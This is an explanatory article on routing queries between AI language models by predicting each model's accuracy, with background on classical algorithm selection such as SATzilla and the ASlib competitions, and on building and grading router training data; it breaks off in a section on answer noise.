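# Routing Between AI Models by Predicting Their Accuracy on Each Input

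## Choosing a model by predicting its accuracy

Model routing is the practice of choosing which of several AI models will answer each input. Most current work concerns large language models, programs that generate text in reply to a written request, or query. A company with a customer assistant may have a dozen such models, some cheap and some expensive, and a router is the software that sends each query to one of them. Predictive routers choose before any model has answered. They estimate from the query alone how likely each model is to get it right, using a regression or a probabilistic classifier fitted to records of which models answered earlier queries correctly. The computer scientist John Rice set out the idea for algorithms in general in 1976.

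### Why the choice varies with the input

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word, and prices vary widely between models. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) lists fourteen models from seven vendors whose prices in August 2026 ran from 28 cents to 50 dollars per million output tokens.

A higher price does not reliably buy more accuracy. *Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) measured five candidates on nine sets of test problems, counting one model at two settings of reasoning effort as two candidates. The most expensive candidate cost between 11 and 49 times as much per call as the cheapest, depending on the problem set. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the most expensive candidate solved 89.5% at an average of $3.73 per thousand calls, while deepseek-v4-flash solved 89.3% for $0.90 and the cheapest solved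 51.8% for $0.13. Someone who knew in advance which problems the cheapest candidate would solve could send it those and send the rest to the most expensive one. If each candidate cost about the same on every problem, that would cut the bill roughly in half compared with using the most expensive candidate throughout.

A router's savings depend on the price ratio between the models and on how many queries still need the expensive one. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives a formula for two models. If the expensive model costs ρ times as much per query as the cheap one and receives a share φ of queries, routing cuts the bill by a factor of ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ) compared with sending every query to the expensive model. With ρ = 25 and φ = 5%, that is about 11. The formula assumes that both models receive queries of the same length,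 but hard queries tend to be longer. In the paper's example, 2% of queries go to the expensive model, and the saving drops from a factor of 16.9 to 1.46 when each of them uses a hundred times as many tokens as the other queries.

Candidate models also fail on different inputs, so a weaker model sometimes succeeds where a stronger one fails. *Fly-Swat or Cannon?* (Šakota, Peyrard and West, 2023) compared four language models of very different sizes on 14 datasets. On 33% of the queries, the largest model and at least one smaller model both succeeded, so using a smaller model that succeeded could have saved money. On another 11%, only smaller models succeeded, so choosing one that did would also have raised accuracy.

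How much a router can improve accuracy depends heavily on which models are in the pool. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) ran nine models, from Claude Opus 4.6 down to small open models, on 14,469 exam questions and programming problems. All nine were right on 52.5% of them, and all nine were wrong on 12.8%. A router can improve accuracy only on the remaining 34.7%, where some models were right and others wrong, though it can still pick the cheapest model when all of them are right. In a second pool of twenty small models of similar size, the models split this way on 86% of queries.

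### The pipeline

The models available for selection form the candidate pool, which stays fixed while the router is in use. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, divide most routers into two parts. A correctness predictor gives each candidate a score for the query at hand, and a choice rule turns the scores into one pick. Building and running such a router goes as follows:

1. The builder runs every candidate on every query in a training set and marks the answers, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The resulting table, with one row per query and one column per candidate, is the label matrix.
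2. The builder fits the correctness predictor to the label matrix, so that it reproduces the marks as well as it can from features of the queries.
3. When a new query arrives, the predictor computes one number for each candidate.
4. The choice rule picks the candidate with the highest value. If only accuracy matters, the value is the predicted probability of a right answer; if cost matters too, the rule first subtracts a charge for it.
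5. The router runs that candidate, and no other, on the query.

Most of the expense comes from building the label matrix, because every candidate model has to answer every training query. After that, each new query requires one prediction and one model call. Kotthoff (2012), in *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems*, observes that a selector is pointless if running it takes more resources than solving the problem. Current predictors use far fewer resources than that. Varshney and colleagues' predictor runs each query through a separate language model to obtain its features, and this added 0.76% to the bill on their pool of large models.

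Šakota and colleagues give an early example of the whole sequence for language models. They trained a predictor on about 14,000 queries. It takes a query and a marker naming one candidate model, and predicts the score that model will get. The input doesn't identify the dataset the query came from. On the test queries, the router matched the largest model's performance at 63% lower cost.

### Terms and a worked example

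The correctness y(x,m) is 1 if candidate model m answers query x correctly and 0 otherwise, so the label matrix is a table of y values. The correctness predictor p̂_m(x) estimates the probability that y(x,m) = 1. A probability suits this better than a yes-or-no prediction, partly because models are inconsistent. Lee asked fourteen models the same 294 questions twice with identical settings, and correctness changed for 5.37% of the 4,116 model-question pairs.

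A router r maps each query x to one candidate, r(x). Over N test queries x₁ to x_N, its accuracy is the share on which the chosen candidate is right:

accuracy of r = (1/N) Σᵢ y(xᵢ, r(xᵢ))

Researchers usually place this number between two others, the scores of the best single model and the oracle router. The best single model is the candidate with the highest average score, used for every query. The oracle router is a hypothetical router that has every candidate's result in advance and always picks a candidate that answers correctly, if there is one.

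accuracy of the best single model = maxₘ (1/N) Σᵢ y(xᵢ, m)

accuracy of the oracle router = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₘ y(xᵢ, m)

The formulas for the accuracy of the best single model and the oracle differ only in the order of two operations. The first averages each candidate's accuracy over the queries and then takes the maximum over candidates, while the second takes the maximum for each query and then averages. The oracle's accuracy is therefore never lower than the best single model's. A router's oracle gap is the oracle's accuracy minus the router's accuracy.

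Suppose there are five queries and three candidate models, A, B and C, with the marks below. The example router sends query 4 to B and the other four to A.

| Query | A | B | C | Example router | Oracle router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A: 1 | A or C: 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A: 1 | A: 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A: 1 | A or B: 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B: 1 | B: 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A: 0 | C: 1 |
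| Accuracy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

A is the best single model, with an accuracy of 0.6. The oracle scores 1.0 because at least one candidate is right on each query, so using A throughout leaves an oracle gap of 0.4. The example router scores 0.8, which halves the gap to 0.2. To do this, it needs only a predictor that ranks B highest on query 4 and A highest on the others. It gets query 5 wrong because only C is right there. Routing can also do harm. If the router had also sent query 2 to B, its accuracy would have fallen to 0.6, the same as A's.

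Real routers close much less of the gap than this. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routing methods on a pool of twenty small language models and fifteen datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the averages from that comparison: 48.79% for a random choice, 68.01% for the best single model, 71.94% for the best router and 91.64% for the oracle. The best router closed about a sixth of the gap between the best single model and the oracle. Another router, RouterDC, scored 61.33%, well below the best single model.

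### Methods that look at answers first

A predictive router chooses a model before any answer exists, whereas cascades and rerankers generate answers first and then judge them. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) proposes a cascade that sends the query to one model, scores the reply, and passes the query to the next model if the score is too low. Reranking runs several models on the same query and compares their answers. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes one such system, LLM-Blender, which ranks the answers in pairs and merges the best into a single reply. These methods have more information than a router, since a reply can reveal a mistake that could not be predicted from the question. They also cost more per query, because a cascade always runs its first model and runs later ones whenever it escalates, and reranking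 runs every model it compares. A router runs only one model but cannot correct a bad choice. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) attributes the success of routing to estimates made before generation and the success of cascading to estimates made after it. It also combines the two in a system that can switch to any other model after an answer is generated, which improved on the separate methods by up to 8% on RouterBench, a standard set of routing data.

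### Choosing per input or per task

A simpler policy assigns one model to each kind of task, such as translation or programming. This requires only a table and can capture much of the gain from routing. The 294 questions that Lee used fall into seven task types. If a question counts as answered only when the model got it right in both runs, the best single model answered 245 and the oracle 274. A table that used the best model for each task type answered 266, which recovers 21 of the 29 questions between them. Seven of the remaining eight were programming problems. A version that also distinguished the language of the question, and broke near-ties in favour of the cheaper model, answered 262 for $3.33 a run, against $7.69 for the best single model. Lee chose the models and scored them on the same questions, so these figures somewhat overstate how well the table would do on new questions.

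The larger comparison by Li and colleagues partly supports this. Using the best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight, would have scored 73.10%, slightly more than the best router that chose a model for each query. But the oracle would still have scored 18.5 points higher, compared with a gap of fewer than 3 points in Lee's data. The possible gain from routing within a task evidently depends on the pool of models and the questions.

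Outside a benchmark, queries arrive without task labels, so a router can't use a table of each model's accuracy by task unless something labels the queries first. A correctness predictor works from the query itself. If it learns only to tell programming from translation, it will send every programming query to the same model, just as the table would. It can improve on the table by learning differences within a task, for instance that a cheap model can handle short programming exercises but not long ones.

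### Why predict a number for each candidate

The main reason to predict each candidate's accuracy, rather than train a classifier to name the best candidate directly, is that users differ in how much accuracy they will give up to save money, and a user's preference may change with their budget. Routers express this preference as a cost weight, λ. A common rule picks the candidate with the highest predicted accuracy minus λ times its cost, so λ can change without retraining the predictor.

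Suppose the predicted accuracy is 0.90 for a model that costs 10 units per call and 0.80 for one that costs 1 unit. With λ = 0.005, subtracting λ times the cost leaves 0.85 and 0.795, so the router chooses the more expensive model. With λ = 0.02, the same predictions give 0.70 and 0.78, so it chooses the cheaper one.

If a classifier is trained to predict the winning model, its training labels depend on λ. In the five-query example, only A is right on query 2, so A is the winner when λ is low. If A is expensive and λ is high enough, the label becomes B or C. The router in *Efficient Omni-modal Large Language Model Inference via Per-Query Modality Selection* (2026) directly predicts which kinds of input, such as sound or images, a model should process for a given query, so it has to be retrained for each value of λ. To avoid this retraining, *CARROT* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025)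 predicts accuracy and cost separately for each model. *HM-ROUTER* (2026), which picks a language model together with the software that runs it as an agent, also uses the same predictions whether or not it takes cost into account.

Separate predictions also make the pool easier to change. Kotthoff notes that with one performance model per algorithm, adding an algorithm means training one new model and removing an algorithm means deleting its model, whereas a selector trained on the whole pool needs retraining.

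If a user's λ will never change, predicting the winner directly has an advantage, because training can concentrate on the queries where a wrong choice matters most. The omni-modal router does this by giving those queries more weight. A per-candidate predictor is trained to get every number right, although a choice by accuracy alone depends only on their order. Kotthoff remarks that the predictions may be wildly inaccurate so long as they rank the algorithms correctly. Once the rule includes cost, however, the size of the errors matters too. If the true probabilities in the example above are 0.90 and 0.80 but the predictor returns 0.90 and 0.60, the order is still right, but at λ = 0.02 the router picks the expensive candidate (0.70 against 0.58) when it should pick the cheap one.

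## Performance regression in classical algorithm selection

Researchers chose algorithms by predicted performance long before they routed queries between language models. Most of this work concerns combinatorial problems such as scheduling and planning, where a program searches an enormous number of possible answers. The programs differ mainly in how long they take, so researchers usually predict runtime.

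### Rice's formulation

In *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975, published as an article in 1976), Rice described algorithm selection in terms of problems, their features, algorithms, and a measure of how well each algorithm performs on each problem. The aim is to find a selection mapping S that takes the features f(x) of a problem x and returns an algorithm that performs well on x. Later authors call a single problem an instance.

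| Rice's component | Choosing a solver for a logic formula | Choosing a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | a formula | a query |
| Features | counts and statistics of the formula | a list of numbers computed from the text |
| Algorithms | the available solvers | the candidate pool |
| Performance measure | runtime | a mark for a right or wrong answer |
| Selection mapping | lowest predicted runtime | highest predicted value |

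*ASlib* (Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues, 2015) defines the goal more exactly as finding the mapping s from instances to algorithms that optimises the expected value of m(i, s(i)), where m is a performance measure and the instances i are drawn from a distribution D. Because the expectation is taken over D, the best selector for one mix of instances may be a poor one for another.

Rice called the choice of good features one of the "most important, yet nebulous" aspects of the algorithm selection problem. Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018) report in *Automated Algorithm Selection* that practical selectors took decades to arrive. Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, trace the use of regression back to at least the mid-1990s. One early system they describe came close to a correctness predictor. Howe and co-authors fitted linear regressions to predict the runtime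 and probability of success of several planning programs, then ordered the programs by success probability divided by expected runtime.

### SATzilla step by step

The best-known selector of this kind, SATzilla, chooses among solvers for the Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT). A SAT instance is a formula of true-or-false variables, and the solver must determine whether any assignment of values makes the formula true. The formula is usually a list of clauses, such as "a or not b", that must all hold at once. A solver can finish one formula in milliseconds and need weeks for another of the same size.

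Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) describe the version of SATzilla they entered in the 2007 SAT Competition. They collected 4,811 formulas from earlier contests and ran seven solvers on each, stopping any run that reached 1,200 seconds of processor time. They discarded the formulas that no solver finished, about a third of the total, and used 40% of the rest for training.

The SATzilla team described each formula with 48 numbers. Some are simple counts, such as the number of clauses, the number of variables and the ratio between them. Others summarise how many clauses each variable appears in, or how often variables appear negated. The rest come from trial runs of search procedures, limited to one second per procedure. The team started from a published set of 84 features and left out several that took too long to compute, because that time counts towards SATzilla's runtime.

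For each solver they then fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression with a small penalty on large coefficients. It predicts the logarithm of the runtime, because raw runtimes vary too widely to fit well. The inputs are a selection of the 48 features and of products of two features. If Φ is the table of these inputs, with one row per training formula, and y is the list of log runtimes, the coefficients are

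w = (δI + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀy

where I is the identity matrix and δ = 0.001 sets the size of the penalty. The predicted log runtime for a new formula is the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by its coefficient. More elaborate regressions were slower and not accurate enough to make up for it. The team did add one refinement. It fitted separate regressions for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, and blended the two predictions with weights that depend on a classifier's guess about which type the formula is.

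SATzilla handles a new formula as follows:

1. It runs one or two fixed solvers, called pre-solvers, for a few seconds to catch easy formulas. On randomly generated formulas, five seconds of one solver and two of another solved about 63%.
2. It computes the features. If this takes more than 60 seconds, it runs a fixed backup solver instead. That happened with 19% of the formulas from industrial applications.
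3. It predicts the log runtime of each solver in its pool.
4. It runs the solver with the lowest prediction. If that solver crashes, it runs the next one.

Each solver added to the pool brings another imperfect prediction that can cause a wrong choice, so the team searched for the subset of the seven solvers that worked best on separate validation data. For random formulas, the best subset had three solvers.

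In the 2007 competition, which had more than 30 entrants, SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze. In the team's own tests on a mixture of all formula types, it averaged 159 seconds per formula, compared with 389 for the best single solver, including the time spent computing features and pre-solving. It was more than three times as fast as the best single solver on random formulas but only about 23% faster on industrial ones. Pre-solving produced part of these gains, so they don't measure the effect of the regression alone.

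Algorithm selection systems did well enough that developers of individual solvers resented them. Bischl and colleagues report that from 2013 the SAT competitions excluded entries that explicitly combined more than two solvers.

### Runs that hit the time limit

When a run reaches the time limit, the researcher knows only that the true runtime is longer. Statisticians call such data censored. *Run2Survive* (Tornede, Wever and colleagues, 2020) reports that 73.5% of the runs in one standard data set for algorithm selection are censored.

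The simplest ways of handling runs that hit the time limit distort the data. Dropping them leaves mostly fast runs, which makes the predictions too optimistic. Recording the time limit as the runtime also makes slow algorithms look faster than they are. Another common choice is to record ten times the limit. This matches PAR10, the field's usual evaluation score, which is the average runtime with timeouts counted the same way.

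SATzilla's developers imputed runtimes for unfinished runs with a method that Schmee and Hahn published in 1979. The method first fits a regression using the time limit as the runtime of each unfinished run. It then replaces each of those runtimes with the mean of the regression's predicted normal distribution for that run, restricted to values above the time limit. It refits the regression with these estimates and repeats the last two steps until the estimates converge.

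Studies disagree about whether this helps. In Xu and colleagues' earlier experiments, it was significantly better than dropping the unfinished runs or recording the time limit as their runtime. Tornede and colleagues found no benefit for a selector that fits one random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to each algorithm. The earlier experiments measured the error of the predicted runtimes, while Tornede and colleagues measured the PAR10 of the chosen algorithms. Both results could be right, because more accurate runtime predictions don't always change which algorithm is predicted to be fastest.

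Tornede and colleagues' own system, Run2Survive, uses survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for studies that end before all the patients have died. For each algorithm a, it estimates a survival function

S_a(t, x) = P(T ≥ t | x)

The survival function gives the probability that the algorithm is still running at time t on an instance with features x. Unfinished runs can inform the estimate without a made-up runtime, since the algorithm was still running at every moment up to the time limit. A random survival forest estimates the function using trees that group similar instances and compare the number of runs that finish at each moment with the number still running.

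A selector that predicts the full distribution of runtimes can account for the risk of a timeout. Suppose the limit is 1,000 seconds. Solver A always takes 500 seconds, while solver B takes 10 seconds nine times out of ten and otherwise times out. If a timeout counts as 1,000 seconds, B averages 109 seconds and is the better choice. Under PAR10, which counts a timeout as ten times the limit, B averages 1,009 seconds and A is better.

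Tornede and colleagues tested three versions of Run2Survive on 26 data sets. One minimised expected runtime, one minimised expected PAR10, and one used a penalty for long runs that they tuned to each data set. All three had better mean and median scores than every other method in the comparison. The tuned version beat the single best solver on all but one data set, which none of the other methods did. The tuned version was better than the expected-runtime version on 11 data sets and worse on 7, so the advantage of avoiding risk is uneven. The comparison left out pre-solvers, which most practical systems use.

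Xu and colleagues later avoided the problem by predicting a solver's score under the competition's rules, where an unfinished run scores zero. Language-model routers that predict correctness are similar, because a wrong answer scores zero and leaves nothing to estimate.

### What the model should learn

*HARRIS* (2022) raises the objection that regression may solve a harder problem than necessary, since only the order of the algorithms matters.

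Suppose two solvers take 10 and 1,000 seconds on a formula, and the regression predicts 100 and 300. Both predictions are far off, but the solver with the lower predicted time is still the faster one. On another formula, the solvers take 100 and 110 seconds and the regression predicts 108 and 105, so selecting by predicted time picks the slower solver even though both predictions are within 10% of the true times. Training a regression mostly reduces the errors on the first formula because they are larger, although they don't affect the choice.

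Kotthoff replies that inaccurate predictions can still be in the right order. Another reply is that a wrong choice may waste little time, as in the example, where the wrong choice on the second formula adds only ten seconds. In general, if every prediction is within a factor k of the true runtime, the chosen solver takes at most k² times as long as the best one. With predictions within a factor of 1.1, it takes at most 21% longer. The guarantee is weak when predictions are rough, since with errors of up to a factor of ten, the chosen solver could take 100 times as long as the best one.

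The direct alternative to regression is to train one classifier to predict the best algorithm. Xu and colleagues object that a plain classifier treats all mistakes as equally bad, although choosing a solver nearly as fast as the best one hardly matters. Cost-sensitive classification fixes this by weighting each training instance by the time lost through a wrong choice. An instance that only one solver finishes within the time limit then counts for much more than one on which all solvers take about the same time.

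SATzilla moved to a pairwise version of this idea in 2011. For each pair of solvers, a classifier predicts which is faster, and the solver with the most votes wins. Each training instance is weighted by the difference in runtime between the two solvers. This method needs k(k − 1)/2 classifiers for k algorithms. *Learning to Select SAT Encodings for Pseudo-Boolean and Linear Integer Constraints* (2023) reduces a pool of 81 options, which would have needed 3,240 classifiers, to 6 options, which need 15.

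Ranking methods learn the order of the algorithms, an approach that has returned in some language-model routers. They ignore the size of the differences, so HARRIS combines the two objectives:

loss = α × regression loss + (1 − α) × ranking loss

With α = 1 this is ordinary regression, and with α = 0 it is pure ranking.

Nearest-neighbour methods find the training instances most similar to the new one and choose the algorithm that did best on them, without fitting a model. *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (Nikolić, 2011) presents such a selector as more efficient than SATzilla and much simpler. *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* describes it as an advantage that the approach doesn't require guessing the form of the relation between features and performance.

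Kotthoff combined regression and classification by feeding the predictions of several regressions into a classifier that makes the final choice. This beat picking the algorithm with the best predicted performance. AutoFolio automatically searches for the best selection method on each data set and can choose either regression or classification. It often settles on SATzilla's pairwise classification, according to *A case study of algorithm selection for the traveling thief problem* (2016).

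The evidence favours neither regression nor classification in general. In Tornede and colleagues' tests, one regression forest per algorithm, pairwise classification and nearest neighbours were all competitive, while a plain classifier that predicted the winning algorithm was consistently worse. Unlike the other three, it learned only which algorithm won each training instance, not by how much.

### ASlib and the competitions

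For years, researchers tested selectors on different data or in contests meant for individual solvers. Bischl and colleagues built ASlib, a shared library of data sets called scenarios, to make comparisons easier. Each scenario contains the performance of every algorithm on every instance, the instance features, and the time taken to compute those features. A researcher can test a selector by looking up the results instead of running the algorithms.

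Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018), in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, report on two contests that used this format. They scored each selector by how much of the gap between the single best solver and the oracle it left open:

remaining gap = (selector's cost − oracle's cost) / (single best solver's cost − oracle's cost)

The share of the gap that the selector closed is 1 minus the ratio of the selector's gap to the oracle to the single best solver's gap to the oracle. If the single best solver averages 400 seconds, the oracle 100 and the selector 200, the selector has closed two thirds of the gap. A negative share means that the selector did worse than always using the single best solver.

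The 2015 competition had 13 scenarios, all about runtime. The organisers trained the submitted systems themselves, allowed each 12 hours of processor time per scenario, and averaged three measures over ten splits into training and test data. The 2017 competition had 11 scenarios, some about solution quality. Entrants submitted predictions for one test set, and the organisers scored the runtime scenarios on PAR10 alone. Each competition had eight entries from four groups. The table shows selected results.

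| Year | System | Method | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | zilla (winner) | pairwise cost-sensitive forests, pre-solving | 63.4% |
| 2015 | AutoFolio (third) | automatic search over methods | 61.0% |
| 2015 | LLAMA-regrPairs (unofficial) | regression on the difference between each pair | 60.5% |
| 2015 | LLAMA-regr (unofficial) | one regression per algorithm | 57.5% |
| 2015 | sunny (seventh) | nearest neighbours, schedule of solvers | 51.8% |
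| 2017 | ASAP.v2 (winner) | random forest, trained jointly with a pre-solving schedule | 62% |
| 2017 | Sunny-fkvar (third) | nearest neighbours with feature selection | 57% |
| 2017 | AS-ASL (last) | regressions combined by a classifier | −151% |

The 2015 winner was a descendant of SATzilla that used pairwise classification instead of runtime regression. But the two LLAMA systems, which the organisers added for comparison, came within six points of it despite being untuned and having no pre-solvers. The differences between the 2015 entries were not statistically significant, and neither were those between the top six in 2017.

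Luck also influenced the 2017 result. The organisers reran ASAP.v2 on one scenario with 1,500 random seeds and found that it had less than a 0.5% chance of doing as well as it did in the competition. With its median score on that scenario, ASAP.v2 would have finished third overall.

The 2017 scenario most like choosing between language models involved choosing among 30 machine-learning algorithms for each of 105 data sets, judged by the quality of the results. Six of the eight entries closed 5% of the gap or less, and the best closed 22%. The organisers then tried a simple random forest on 100 random splits of the data. It closed no more than 10% of the gap on half of the splits, and did worse than the single best algorithm on 18%. The oracle was only about 2% better than the single best algorithm in this scenario, which left little room for wrong choices.

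The measure also depends on the oracle being realistic. In another scenario, most of the best solvers used random search and the data included only one run of each. The oracle could pick a solver that had been lucky, making the gap look larger than any selector could close. Lindauer and colleagues advise against using that scenario.

### Very large pools

The competition scenarios had between 2 and 31 algorithms, few enough to run each of them on every training instance. Running them all is impossible when the candidates are all the possible settings of one program's parameters, which often number more than 10⁵⁰ according to Bischl and colleagues. Tornede and colleagues use the term extreme algorithm selection for choosing from much larger collections than usual. It requires features of the algorithms as well as the instances, and a description of an algorithm paired with an instance is called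 dyadic.

Hutter and colleagues built runtime models of this kind for programs with many parameters. They represent the program's settings as a vector θ and the instance as a vector z, then fit a single regression f(θ, z) to all the recorded runs, even if those cover few of the possible pairs. To choose settings for a new instance, a selector computes f for each candidate θ, which can include settings that have never been run, and picks the one with the lowest predicted runtime.

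The regression model needs terms that combine the algorithm's parameters θ with the instance's features z, such as products of the two, or a method like a decision tree that can split on both. If it only added them, as in f(θ, z) = a·θ + b·z, the term b·z would be the same for every candidate, so the same settings would come out best on every instance. Hutter and colleagues used random forests and approximate Gaussian processes, a type of regression that also estimates its own uncertainty. They tested the models with 11 algorithms on new instances, new settings and both at once, and the models predicted runtimes substantially better than earlier methods did.

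Their experiments measured the accuracy of the predicted runtimes, not the quality of the resulting choices. They also described the versions of a single program by their parameters, which all versions share. Solvers written by different people don't share a list of parameters, so someone has to find features that describe them all.

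## Building the training data

Running a dozen candidate language models on every training query is affordable, and most published routers learn from a complete label matrix built this way. The builder has to decide which queries to include, how to grade the answers and how many times to repeat each run, and each choice affects what the correctness predictor learns.

### A complete matrix: SPROUT

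Somerstep and colleagues built a dataset called SPROUT to train their CARROT router. It holds the answers of 13 language models to 44,241 prompts from six sources.

| Source | Kind of query | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes | requests that GPT-4 wrote to resemble those of real users | 19,455 |
| MMLU-Pro | multiple-choice exam questions | 11,786 |
| MATH | mathematics problems | 9,884 |
| RAGBench | questions to answer from supplied documents | 1,827 |
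| MuSR | multi-step reasoning about short narratives | 748 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | 541 |

The first three sources supply 93% of the prompts, so a predictor that uses SPROUT is trained on comparatively few questions about documents. The team used 70% of the prompts for training and split the rest evenly between validation and testing.

Each model received only the question, in its own chat format. An older dataset, RouterBench, had put worked examples before some questions, which real users seldom do. The models answered in their own words, so simple text matching would have missed many correct answers. The team instead had another model, Llama 3.1 70B, compare each answer with a reference answer. They stored each answer's text, score, and input and output token counts. Token counts are more useful than dollar amounts because anyone can use them to recalculate the cost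 when prices change.

Filling the matrix took 44,241 × 13 = 575,133 model calls, and grading doubles that to about 1.15 million. If prompts and answers each averaged 500 tokens, generating the answers would cost about $1,000 at the prices listed with the dataset, with two thirds going to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Grading would add about $500 if the grader read 1,000 tokens per answer. Models that reason at length cost far more. Filling the column for a model that wrote 10,000 tokens per answer at $50 per million tokens would cost about $22,000.

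### Grades and thresholds

Exact-match correctness is the simplest label. A program extracts the final answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, and compares it with the reference. Each candidate's column then contains only zeros and ones. Exact matching works only for questions with a short reference answer, and it marks a right answer as wrong if the program can't find it in the model's response.

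Other measures allow partial credit. Reading-comprehension tests often use F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. A builder can fit a regression to these scores, or count every answer that reaches a chosen threshold as correct.

The threshold can change which model looks better. Suppose answers receive 0, 1 or 2 points. Model A always gets 1, while model B gets 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so both average 1 point. B passes half the time whether the threshold is 1 or 2, but A always passes at 1 and never passes at 2.

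Many requests, such as those for advice or a summary, have no reference answer. For these, builders often use a language model as a judge, and the predictor learns how likely the judge is to approve each candidate's answer.

### When the judge and the answer key disagree

Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, measured how far a judge's approval can differ from correctness. They ran four Gemma 4 models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, on 51,689 queries. A Gemma model scored each of the 206,756 answers 0, 1 or 2, and only a 2 counted as correct. For two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and MedQA (medicine), they also compared the chosen letter with the answer key.

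| Test | Model | Correct according to the judge | Correct by exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | smallest | 42.4% | 53.2% |
| MMLU | largest | 58.3% | 82.1% |
| MedQA | smallest | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| MedQA | largest | 88.8% | 83.3% |

On MMLU, moving from the smallest model to the largest raised the score by 15.9 points according to the judge but by 28.9 points by exact match. A router trained on the judge's scores would therefore send too few MMLU questions to the largest model. On MedQA the judge overstated the gain, giving 50.7 points where exact match gave 40.4. Garg and Sagtani explain that the judge rewarded confident medical prose even when the chosen letter was wrong.

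The exact-match figures are flawed too, because they leave out answers in which the program found no letter. On MMLU, these made up 12.4% of the smallest model's answers and 5.4% of the largest model's. Counting them as wrong lowers the two scores to about 47% and 78%, still 31 points apart.

Limits on answer length caused some of the disagreement. A 256-token limit cut off 65% of MMLU answers, and a 512-token limit cut off 57% of MedQA answers. The judge usually scored truncated answers 0 or 1, sometimes even when the model had already identified the right option. Garg and Sagtani, who set these limits, recommend one that cuts off fewer than 5% of answers.

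The judge marked 17% of the queries as unsolved by all four models. Garg and Sagtani argue that grading errors inflate this figure, but their results also suggest that such errors could lower it. On MedQA, the judge marked only 3.0% of the questions as unsolved by all four, although the largest model chose the wrong letter on 16.7%. The judge also had the same weights as one of the four models.

They then used the judge's scores to label each of 12,000 queries with the cheapest model that had scored 2, and trained three classifiers as routers to predict the label. The smallest model was the label for 79.3% of the queries. All three classifiers predicted it almost every time and were right on 79.3% to 79.4% of queries, about the same as always picking it. A classifier that received random numbers in place of the query's features did just as well. On MedQA, such a router would send nearly every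 question to the smallest model, which is right 43% of the time, while the largest is right 83% of the time.

Giving the rarer labels more weight in training made a classifier predict all four. It then identified each label correctly 31% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing. The imbalance explains why the classifiers kept predicting the same model, but the weak result after reweighting suggests that the features, such as text length and punctuation counts, contained little useful information.

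A per-candidate predictor can fail in a similar way, even though it has no majority label to predict. If the features are uninformative, its prediction for each candidate stays close to that candidate's average accuracy, and the router picks the same candidate for every query.

### Human preferences as labels

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) trained routers on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply or declare a tie. Filtering left about 65,000 votes on 64 models, an average of about 32 for each of the 2,016 possible pairs. That is too few to learn which queries one model in a particular pair answers better than the other.

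To get more votes per comparison, they grouped the models into ten tiers by their leaderboard scores. They treated the top two tiers as a single strong model and the third as a single weak one. The predictor estimates the probability that the strong model wins on query q, and training maximises

Σ log P(outcome | q)

over the recorded wins, losses and ties. The router sends a query to the strong model if the estimated probability of a win reaches a threshold α, so a higher α sends more queries to the weak model.

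A win probability compares two models without showing whether either is right, since a tie may mean that both answered correctly or that both failed. Preferences can therefore be derived from a label matrix, but the matrix cannot be recovered from them. When Somerstep and colleagues compared their router with one that predicts win probabilities, they counted the expensive model as the winner only if it was right and the cheap one was wrong. A rule from the company Not Diamond also favours the expensive model when both are wrong, which adds cost without improving accuracy.

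Training on the votes worked well for conversation but badly elsewhere, so Ong and colleagues added two kinds of data. The first was about 1,500 MMLU questions with known answers, about 2% of the training set. The second was about 120,000 comparisons between GPT-4 and a cheaper model, Mixtral 8x7B, judged by GPT-4. The comparisons cost only about $700 because an existing dataset contained GPT-4's answers.

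The table gives results for one of their routers, which scores each model by combining learned model and query vectors. Each figure is the share of queries that must go to GPT-4 to gain half the quality difference between GPT-4 and Mixtral, so lower is better.

| Test | Random choice | Votes only | Votes plus added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench (open-ended conversation) | 49.0% | 25.3% | 13.4% (judged comparisons) |
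| MMLU | 50.1% | 45.0% | 35.5% (MMLU questions) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50.0% | 53.6% | 38.8% (judged comparisons) |

On GSM8K, the router trained only on votes did worse than random choice. Ong and colleagues found that routers did better on tests that resembled their training data, which would explain why so few MMLU questions helped so much. The additions helped BERT, a larger classifier, even more. On MT Bench, BERT needed 78.1% with votes alone, far worse than random, and 19.6% with the judged comparisons.

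### Noise from a single answer

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p = 0.6, a single run gets a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. That score has a variance of p(1 − p) = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.49. The average score over k independent runs has the same expected value, 0.6, but a variance of 0.24/k.

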